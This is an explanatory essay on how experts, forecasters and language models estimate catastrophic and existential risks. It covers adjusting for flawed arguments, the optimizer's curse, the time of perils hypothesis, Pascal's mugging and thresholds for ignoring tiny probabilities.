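*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the Open Nuclear Network, which worked on the study. Participants also explained the mechanisms behind their estimates and forecast the effects of particular policies. These included a communication network, secure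 against cyber attacks, for all the nuclear-armed states, and a regular review in each country of how an accidental launch might happen.

Asking for mechanisms is an improvement, because each policy addresses only some causes of war. A communication network could stop a government from mistaking a false alarm for an attack, but it would not stop a leader who had decided to use nuclear weapons. If an expert attributes two of her five percentage points of risk to false alarms and misunderstandings, and thinks the network would prevent a quarter of those wars, she should estimate that it reduces the risk by half a percentage point. If she attributes only half a point to those causes, the reduction should be an eighth of a point. When an expert explains the danger in words and then gives a new total, nobody can tell whether her number follows from her explanation.

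Policy forecasts are also hard to check after the event. If every state joins the network, nobody will observe the risk without it. Even if the network operated in some years and not in others, a risk of 5% over two decades would produce too few wars to compare.

### Agreement among language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a question from a survey of AI researchers. The answers were much closer together than those of any human panel on AI risk. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

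Close agreement is good evidence only if the answers are at least partly independent. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, averaging n of them is about as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For 241 models, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of two independent forecasters, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves about one. Nobody knows the true correlation, but developers train their models on much of the same text, including published estimates of this very risk. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The paper accepts that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgement and may be something like an average of what people have written.

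More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, so the higher estimates may reflect something that weaker models miss, but they may also result from differences in training. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, although it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones, which could be because they have more accurate information about AI or because their training texts overlap more.

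The models also chose a cause from a list of four, and 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI. That answer names a category of catastrophe but doesn't give steps that someone could examine or interrupt. The paper suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers leave published ones out of the training data. If the estimates then varied widely, the agreement on 10% would mostly be the result of models repeating published estimates. If they stayed near 10%, the models might still have absorbed the same arguments from other text, and a reader would need to examine those arguments to see whether they support the number.

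## What doubt about a model does to its answer

An argument can convince every expert who reads it and still contain a mistake, so examining the arguments behind a number does not settle whether the number is right. Allowing for such mistakes means adjusting the number, but people disagree about the direction. Some say that a very low estimate of risk must be too low, and others say that a charity's very high estimate of its own benefits must be too high. Both can be right, because a person who doubts an argument moves from its answer towards what they would believe without it.

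### An estimate of one in a billion

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues assume a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does:

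P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

The same doubt has quite different effects on other estimates.

| The argument's estimate | After allowing for error |
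|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.99% |

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises estimates below 1 in 1,000 and lowers those above it, because 1 in 1,000 is the assumed risk if the argument fails. A small chance of error barely changes an estimate like Carlsmith's 5%, but it can raise a very low one many times over.

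Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of error from how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They accept, however, that physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

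They also suggest looking separately at the theory, the model built from it, and the calculations:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

An argument can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was based on a flawed theory, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Hospital staff make calculation errors, getting the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases even though they know that lives are at stake. If an argument has a 99% chance of being right at each of these three levels, it has a 3% chance of containing a flaw.

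The risk if the argument fails, P(X|¬A), is much harder to estimate, and retraction rates provide no evidence about it. If it were also one in a billion, the report's estimate would not change. The thousandfold correction therefore depends on a number that Ord and colleagues chose for illustration. Still, anyone who keeps the original estimate must believe either that the argument is almost certainly sound or that the catastrophe would be almost impossible even if the argument were wrong.

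The same reasoning applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was about to begin colliding protons at record energies. Some people feared it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis concluded that there was no significant risk.

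The world then had about 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or 1.5 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues assume the safety case has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they consider generous. The probability of disaster if there is a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think nobody could defend a figure that low without further argument, and conclude that the safety analysis should not have been the final word.

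One analysis put the risk that an earlier collider in the United States would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the analysis contains a flaw.

After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of the collider's safety than it looks. Physicists had been reassured because similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but if one had, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

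This is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an argument with enormous stakes. But the corrected limit was about 2,000 times lower than the original one, so this is not evidence that the flaw hid a danger. A mistake in an argument for safety is only a reason to look for other evidence of safety, which is sometimes plentiful.

The best protection is several independent arguments. The first argument in the LHC analysis was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by natural cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already damaged it. The third, in case the second also failed, was that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent,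 the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The true chance is probably higher, because the arguments share some physics, just as the filter and the alarm in the virus laboratory shared poor maintenance.

### Doubt about the risk and doubt about the remedy

Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world and the risks cancel.

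The same point limits how far their formula can support a claim to avert a catastrophe. A higher baseline risk does not by itself make an action more useful. Suppose that, according to a model, a safety programme would lower a risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. Suppose also that the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is.

| If the model is wrong, the programme | Baseline risk | Risk reduction |
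|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Removes a tenth of the risk | 1 in a million | 101 in a billion |
| Adds a tenth to the risk | 1 in a million | −99 in a billion |

Allowing for error in the model makes the baseline about 500 times higher in every row, but the benefit could stay the same, rise a hundredfold or turn into a harm. This is another reason to value broad safeguards, such as a food reserve, which may help in disasters that the model left out.

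### Estimates that look too good to be true

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should not take high estimates of a charity's effectiveness at face value. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, describes his method, which treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior, meaning what the donor already believes about charities in general. If both have a bell-shaped distribution, each counts in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

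adjusted estimate = (prior/s₀² + new estimate/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

Here s₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is that of the new estimate. Suppose a donor's prior is that charities do 1 ± 1 units of good per dollar, and an analyst reports that one charity does 100 ± 100. The prior has a weight of 1 and the analyst's estimate has a weight of 1/10,000, so the combined estimate is (1 + 0.01) / 1.0001, or about 1.01.

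| New estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 ± 2 | 1.20 |
| 10 ± 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 ± 100 | 1.01 |
| 100 ± 10 | 1.98 |
| 100 ± 1 | 50.5 |

In the first three rows, the more impressive the claim, the less it should sway the donor. Only greater precision helps. It would take 10,000 independent estimates of 100 ± 100 to match the precision of the last row.

Kaas gives a simpler example without bell curves. Before any research, an invention has about a 50% chance of being useless, a 50% chance of being worth 1 unit and a 1-in-10,000 chance of being worth 100. An analysis gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analysis returns 100, that result is four times as likely if the value is 100 as it would be otherwise, so the probability of 100 rises to about 4 in 10,000. The expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54.

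Kaas accepts the mathematics but thinks Karnofsky's priors are far too confident. Under a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a true value of 100 is less likely than a value of 1 by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, which no ordinary evidence could overcome. Kaas cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. A bell-shaped prior would have given this difference almost no probability.

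A donor can also count the prior twice. An analyst who gives an estimate of 100 may already have lowered it from 1,000 because 1,000 seemed too good to be true. If the donor then applies the whole adjustment again, the resulting estimate will be too low.

As an alternative, Kaas considers an all-or-nothing bet, in which an estimate of a charity's impact is either right or worth nothing. He cites an estimate that research on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar, roughly 10,000 times as many as foreign aid at $1,000 per life. AI research would then be the better choice unless the estimate had less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right. But the comparison depends on an extraordinary estimate, which implies that $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by about a tenth of a percentage point, 100,000 times the reduction Greaves and MacAskill assumed for the same sum. Their figure was a lower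 bound, but at that figure, foreign aid saves more of the people alive today.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had never meant to rule out charities that work on existential risk. His prior concerned how much better one action can be than another, not the probability of any particular event. Ordinary charity might also affect the distant future, because people who are helped can go on to help others, and this would narrow the gap between ordinary charity and work on existential risk. He added that a low prior does not make a claim unprovable. If someone picks a random number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each number starts with a negligible probability, but you will believe them when they tell you the result.

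Karnofsky thought donors should support an existential risk charity only if it makes a strong case for its likely impact, beyond arguing that even a tiny chance of success would be worth a great deal. Kaas reaches a similar conclusion. He denies that a donor must support the first charity to name a large number, and he expects organisations to overestimate their own effectiveness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety charity that Karnofsky had criticised, funded Kaas's essay, but the objection to bell-shaped priors holds regardless of who paid for it.

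### Choosing the best of many estimates

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one will usually be too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten projects would each save 10 lives, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The estimates are unbiased, since they average 10, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is 15. A donor who funds the project with the highest estimate will almost always expect to save 15 lives but save only 10.

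The curse is worst when there are many noisy estimates to choose from, as with existential risk. The top-down estimates per dollar in the earlier table differed by a factor of 500,000. The cause with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because it is good and partly because chance inflated its estimate, and we don't know how much each contributed.

Karnofsky's adjustment corrects for this and can change the ranking. With the prior of 1 ± 1, an estimate of 5 ± 1 for a well-studied project becomes 3.0, while an estimate of 20 ± 10 for a speculative one becomes 1.2. But the adjustment deals only with random errors. If every analyst in a field shares an optimistic assumption, more estimates will make the mistaken result look more precise.

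The curse can also make a risk look too small. A government that compares ten reactor designs and builds the one with the lowest estimated risk should expect the true risk to be higher than the estimate.

### Why a long future needs a low risk

The largest claimed benefits depend on humanity surviving for an extremely long time, so an error about future risk can matter more than an error about the intervention. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes period risk, such as the risk in one century, from cumulative risk, which is the risk that the catastrophe happens at any time over many periods. With a constant risk r per century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is:

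1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

This formula gives the limit mentioned earlier. The risk per century must be below about 2 in a million for us to cut cumulative risk over a billion years (ten million centuries) by even Bostrom's 10⁻⁸. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of survival falls below 10⁻⁸ after 83 centuries.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows that high existential risk may not be a reason to spend more on reducing it, though people who think the risk is high often take it as one. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 2% per century, removing all of this century's risk raises the expectation from 49 centuries to 50. The benefit is one century in both cases, because humanity faces the same risk again in the next century.

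Using their highest baseline, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that biosecurity costs between $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved, without discounting. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50 to $200 if humanity also faces a total risk of 20% per century, and to $250 to $1,000 if the spending lowers the risk only in this century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

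Reducing risk today can be worth far more if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows Thorstad's results for an action that removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.01% per century |
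|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk never falls, the same action is worth 0.1. The hypothesis can therefore multiply the benefit by 1,600, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny.

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall substantially. He finds no account of how greater wisdom would reduce the risk enough. In one economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but he thinks its results may not apply to risks from new technology, and governments may spend too little anyway. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with a total risk of one in six. Thorstad does not address the argument that advanced AI could bring the other risks under control, which many people worried about AI probably find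 most persuasive.

### Is a 1% chance of a long future enough?

Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In 2025 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that this is not enough to defeat the case for reducing existential risk. He argued that someone calculating expected value should average over all the models they find credible instead of using only the best one. A model with very high stakes can dominate the average even if it has only a 1% chance of being right.

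Thorstad's figures illustrate how much a small doubt about a model can change its answer. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and give a 1% chance to a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. The action is worth 0.1 centuries on the first model and 160 on the second, so its expected value is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160, or about 1.7 centuries. This is 17 times its value on the first model alone. The second model would contribute less than the first only if its probability were below about 1 in 1,600.

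Thorstad answered that the 1% needs an argument. People can invent endless dramatic futures, and most must have tiny probabilities. The probabilities of incompatible scenarios cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most 100 of them can have a 1% chance each. He gives the example of a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and puts its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils hypothesis is more plausible, but the strong version makes several claims: the risk is high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad thinks it is far from obvious that all of these claims together have a 1% chance of being true, or even a 1-in-100,000 chance.

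He also warned against making the same move repeatedly. Someone who assigns 1% to the time of perils, 1% to a vast future population and 1% to a controversial moral theory reduces the expected value by a factor of a million if the three are independent.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1% as an illustration, and his point was that judging a claim probably false is different from judging its probability negligible. He also denied that Thorstad's low starting probability should be the default, because reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and each side needs arguments to persuade the other. He found a future of compulsory carols far less credible than one in which humanity becomes safe.

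Chappell's logic is correct, but as Thorstad points out, it does not supply a probability. The comparison with carols seems unfair, because people want to survive and will try to make themselves safer, whereas hardly anyone wants a world of compulsory carols. "The risk becomes very low" also covers many possible histories, so it can be much more probable than any one of them. But the desire to survive does not by itself make a billion years of safety likely.

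Humanity could have a long future even if the risk falls gradually. Suppose the risk is 50% in the second century, 10% in the tenth, and 1/N in the Nth. Humanity then has a 1-in-10-million chance of lasting a billion years, ten times the 10⁻⁸ discussed above. A 1% risk in the hundredth century is not an absurdly optimistic assumption. Yet humanity's expected survival time over those billion years is only about 17 centuries. If the risk in each century were half as high, it would be about 7,100 centuries. A factor of two in future risk, which no forecaster could detect, therefore changes the expected length of the future by a factor of more than 400.

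Another defender of Chappell's side, a blogger, thinks none of this matters much because the stakes are so large. He supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first, so Thorstad's objections cut the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of 100. But one estimate of the possible number of future people is 10⁵². If that estimate has even a 0.01% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ adds 10²⁸ lives in expectation, or 10²⁶ after dividing by 100. The blogger adds that the critics can't avoid this result by using a model in which probability falls as fast as value rises, because any doubt about that model makes the expected value huge again.

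Karnofsky had identified the same issue in his exchange with Kaas, which is whether the probability of having an impact of at least a given size falls faster than the size rises. If each tenfold increase in impact makes the probability about 32 times smaller, as in one of Kaas's examples, larger and larger impacts contribute less and less to the expected value. If it makes the probability only three times smaller, the largest imaginable impact dominates the expected value. It still dominates if the two possibilities are averaged, because the second always outweighs the first once impacts are large enough.

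The blogger accepts this and says the expected number of future people is probably infinite. A reader objected that every action would then have infinite expected value, since each has some chance of leading to an infinite future, so the calculation would give no reason to prefer reducing extinction risk to anything else. Even with finite numbers, enormous stakes count just as heavily against a project that raises the risk. Chappell allows for this by saying that one high-stakes possibility is enough unless another cancels it. He thinks many projects have no comparable chance of doing vast harm, but whether that is true depends on the particular project, and the size of the future is no evidence for it.

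## Acting on very small probabilities

A donor who accepts that her chance of averting a catastrophe is tiny can still conclude from an expected value calculation that she should give, because the stakes are so large. Many people distrust this reasoning because it also seems to justify giving money to obvious frauds.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this puzzle Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with the same numbers. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return. Pascal thinks the stranger has a 1-in-10-quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance of delivering. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the offer is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet.

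If Pascal assigned the offer a lower probability, the stranger could make up for this by promising more. To resist every offer, Pascal would need either a limit on how good an outcome can be or a probability that falls as fast as the promises grow.

People often defend maximising expected value by saying that it leads to better outcomes in the long run. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, replies that this depends on which gambles a person faces. If Pascal met a new mugger every second for 80 years, and the muggers' chances of being honest were independent, the chance that any of them kept his promise would be about 1 in 4 million.

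Allowing for mistakes about the probability doesn't solve the problem either. Russell imagines two equally common kinds of mugger, one with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other with a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and a Pascal who cannot tell them apart. Pascal should assign both the average probability, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. This halves the value of an offer from a mugger who seems to be the first kind, but multiplies the value of an offer from one who seems to be the second kind by 5,000. Pascal should still pay for a large enough promise, and he should be surprisingly generous to the mugger who looks less honest.

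### A mugger with a mechanism

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with a plague. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the stranger a pint, the factory will stay open and finish the vaccine in time.

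Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million. He therefore has a one-in-a-quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) chance of saving 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. At £2, the pint would then cost £20 per expected life saved, which looks far more cost-effective than malaria nets.

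This mugger has an explicit causal model, with a path from the pint to the vaccine and a probability for each part. Pascal still has no reason to believe it. But unlike the magic, the model has steps he can try to check. For example, he might be able to find out by phone whether the brewery has a vaccine factory.

The mugger then points out that every action has some chance of causing extinction. On the way to one shop, Pascal might pass a diplomatic building and crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange branding might make a future leader rash. He wants to treat the two risks as equal, but the mugger replies that they probably are not exactly equal. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of one in a quadrillion is worth ten lives, which outweighs anything Pascal could want from a shop.

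### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing to maximise expected value when probabilities are this small has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a thousandth of its current value.

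| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts them all gives up a certain year of life and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

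- A reckless theory approves of the whole series, and would give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a vast one.
- A timid theory rejects a trade somewhere, even though it offers an enormous gain for a tiny loss of probability.
- A non-transitive theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

Timidity has odd consequences. Suppose a timid person thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Changing the 10% option so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 out of 100 of the winning cases, and 999 in the other, surely makes it better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life off the smaller. After 1,000 changes in all, the option is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives, with nobody saved otherwise. Each change was an improvement,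 yet the timid person denies that the final option is better than the first.

If timidity comes from a limit on total value, the value of our actions also depends on distant events. Good lives in remote galaxies long ago could bring the universe so close to the limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly count as an improvement.

Some philosophers therefore accept recklessness, which most of them call fanaticism. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines two arguments for it, one of them from Hayden Wilkinson. According to Kosonen, Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up one of two appealing principles. The first, separability, is that a choice should not depend on what happens in places nobody can affect. The second, stochastic dominance, is that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every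 level of value and a better chance of reaching some. But Kosonen adds that Russell found these principles inconsistent, provided that enough good far away can always make up for a loss nearby. If everyone must give up one of them anyway, having to do so is a weaker objection to rejecting fanaticism.

Recklessness also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. To such a person, evidence about how an action works matters only if it changes the probability or value of an outcome. They would consider using a well-tested safeguard and acting on a stranger's story equally good if both had the same expected value.

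### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A simpler rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, lists some proposed thresholds. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

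The table applies Monton's threshold to the two muggings and to Kosonen's estimates of what a $10,000 donation would achieve.

| Action | Chance of averting the catastrophe or getting the reward | Above Monton's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Yes |
| Donating to pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | Yes |
| Buying the pint | 1 in 1 quadrillion | Yes |
| Paying the magical mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | No |
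| Donating to asteroid detection | 1 in 33 quadrillion | No |

Monton's threshold rules out asteroid detection, which has the best-understood mechanism of the five, but allows the pint. The older thresholds rule out everything in the table. No threshold can allow asteroid detection and rule out the pint, because the pint has the higher probability.

Which possibilities fall below a threshold also depends on how people describe them. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the large number is a million, each result has a probability of about one in a million, so Buffon would ignore them all, although the game is clearly worth playing. Kosonen points out that a pandemic might have a tiny chance of ending civilisation between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055, and a tiny chance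 in every other hour, so someone who ignored each hour's chance would ignore the whole risk.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that a person who ignores all probabilities below a threshold becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Once a risk is below the threshold, they see no value in reducing it further or in making the possible disaster less severe.

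Tail discounting avoids some of these problems. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, so it gives the same answer however finely someone divides the hours. Kosonen thinks it would probably not ignore extinction, because the chance of something even worse is large enough to keep extinction out of the ignored range. However, a trader could get someone who uses this rule to pay for something they could have kept for free.

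### Ignoring stories without evidence

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for treating some probabilities as zero. Pascal may know from his experience of strangers in pubs that such stories are almost never true, but he cannot tell from it whether this one has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, 10⁻²⁵ or zero. On this view, he can sometimes round down because his evidence is too coarse, rather than because the probability is small.

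A commenter on the forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes a similar distinction. If extensive observations supported a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new asteroid survey would avert extinction, the commenter would accept that number. A made-up number of the same size could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so it deserves much less trust.

This is the only response in which evidence for a mechanism matters beyond its effect on the probability estimate. It distinguishes asteroid detection from the pint more sensibly than a probability threshold does, though good evidence supports only the astronomical part of the asteroid estimate.

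The post's author replies that people should include such doubts in the probability and then use the result. This seems right in principle. If Pascal has already lowered his estimate to 10⁻¹⁵ because the story is outlandish, ignoring the estimate for the same reason counts his doubt twice. In practice, people cannot adjust a number that finely, and the stranger chose his story to get a drink. Evidence for a mechanism also helps show whether an action is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which Pascal could not tell when choosing a shop.

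Dismissing outlandish stories is risky because some of them are true. For example, a ground sloth that dismissed them would have ignored the threat from the apes whose descendants became human.

### One person or everyone

In several replies to Thornley's story about God's coin, readers argue that he looks at the wrong probability. One reader says that people who mention the high risk from AI are usually discussing what society or a government should do, and assume that it could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agrees that this assumption is safe for a government, but says he has mostly seen the argument used to reassure individuals.

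Another reader thinks the worry also fails for individuals when many small actions add up to a large change. If everybody refuses to act because their own effect is tiny, the outcome could be terrible for everyone when together they could have achieved an extremely good one. If a million people each lower a risk by one in 10 million, they lower it by ten percentage points in total, assuming the effects add.

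Ordinary safety work also involves acting on very small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million airline flights. Pilots still practise for engine failure, although a single session has only a tiny chance of preventing a crash. If every pilot treated that chance as zero and stopped practising, flying would become more dangerous.

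Kosonen gives an extreme example in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each of which can be used at a small cost and has a tiny chance of success. If the operators ignore tiny chances, none of them tries and the asteroid hits, although together they would probably have stopped it. To avoid this result, a person who ignores small probabilities has to ask whether the whole group has a substantial chance of making a difference.

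Kosonen thinks the group working on existential risk has a large enough chance of averting a catastrophe that it should not be ignored. She uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, on which spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. This is above Condorcet's threshold for ignoring small probabilities but below Buffon's, so whether even the group's chance counts may depend on the choice of threshold.

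### How contributions combine

The total also depends on how the contributions combine. Suppose a million people each believe they are lowering a risk by one in 10 million.

| What is really happening | Total reduction |
|---|---|
| Each person removes a separate part of the risk | 10 percentage points |
| Each makes an independent attempt to stop an otherwise certain catastrophe | 9.5 percentage points |
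| All of them rely on the same idea, which has a 1-in-10-million chance of being right | 1 in 10 million |
| The plan works only if two million people take part | None |
| The catastrophe was never going to happen, or nothing could stop it | None |

The independent attempts achieve slightly less than ten points because sometimes more than one succeeds. In the third row, one person would have achieved as much as the million did. Kosonen makes the same point about muggers. No matter how many people pay the same mugger, the chance that any of them gets the reward stays tiny, because he either has magical powers or does not.

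AI safety researchers also rely on shared assumptions, for example that companies will adopt better safety methods. The mugger's customers all depend on something that is almost certainly false, but a shared assumption is much less damaging if it is reasonably likely to be true. For work that would lower the risk by ten percentage points if companies cooperate and by nothing if they don't, a 50% chance of cooperation still leaves an expected reduction of five points.

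Voting shows how much the choice of model can matter when success depends on reaching a threshold. A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Here are three models of an election with a million other voters.

| How the others vote | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of voting yes | 1 in 1,250 |
| Average support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
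| Each has a 49% chance of voting yes | 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

The middle model is the most realistic, because voters rarely know exactly how much support each side has. Its results are consistent with the rule of thumb in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that the chance of deciding an election is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. If the better side would make each of a million people $100 better off, the total benefit is $100 million, so a vote with a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election is worth $1,000 to society. In a country ten times as large, the chance would be a tenth as high but ten times as many people would benefit, so the vote would be worth the same.

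Past elections and polls give voters some idea of how close a result will be. Nobody has comparable evidence on how close a company is to adopting a safety method, or how many more researchers would be needed to persuade it. The argument that small contributions add up therefore needs a causal model of its own, even if each contributor's effect looks too small to be worth modelling.

A group's large total effect also does not show that one more person should join, because the marginal effect of joining can be zero even when the group achieves a great deal. Someone who maximises expected value cares only about that marginal effect, so the group's total matters to her mainly as evidence about it.

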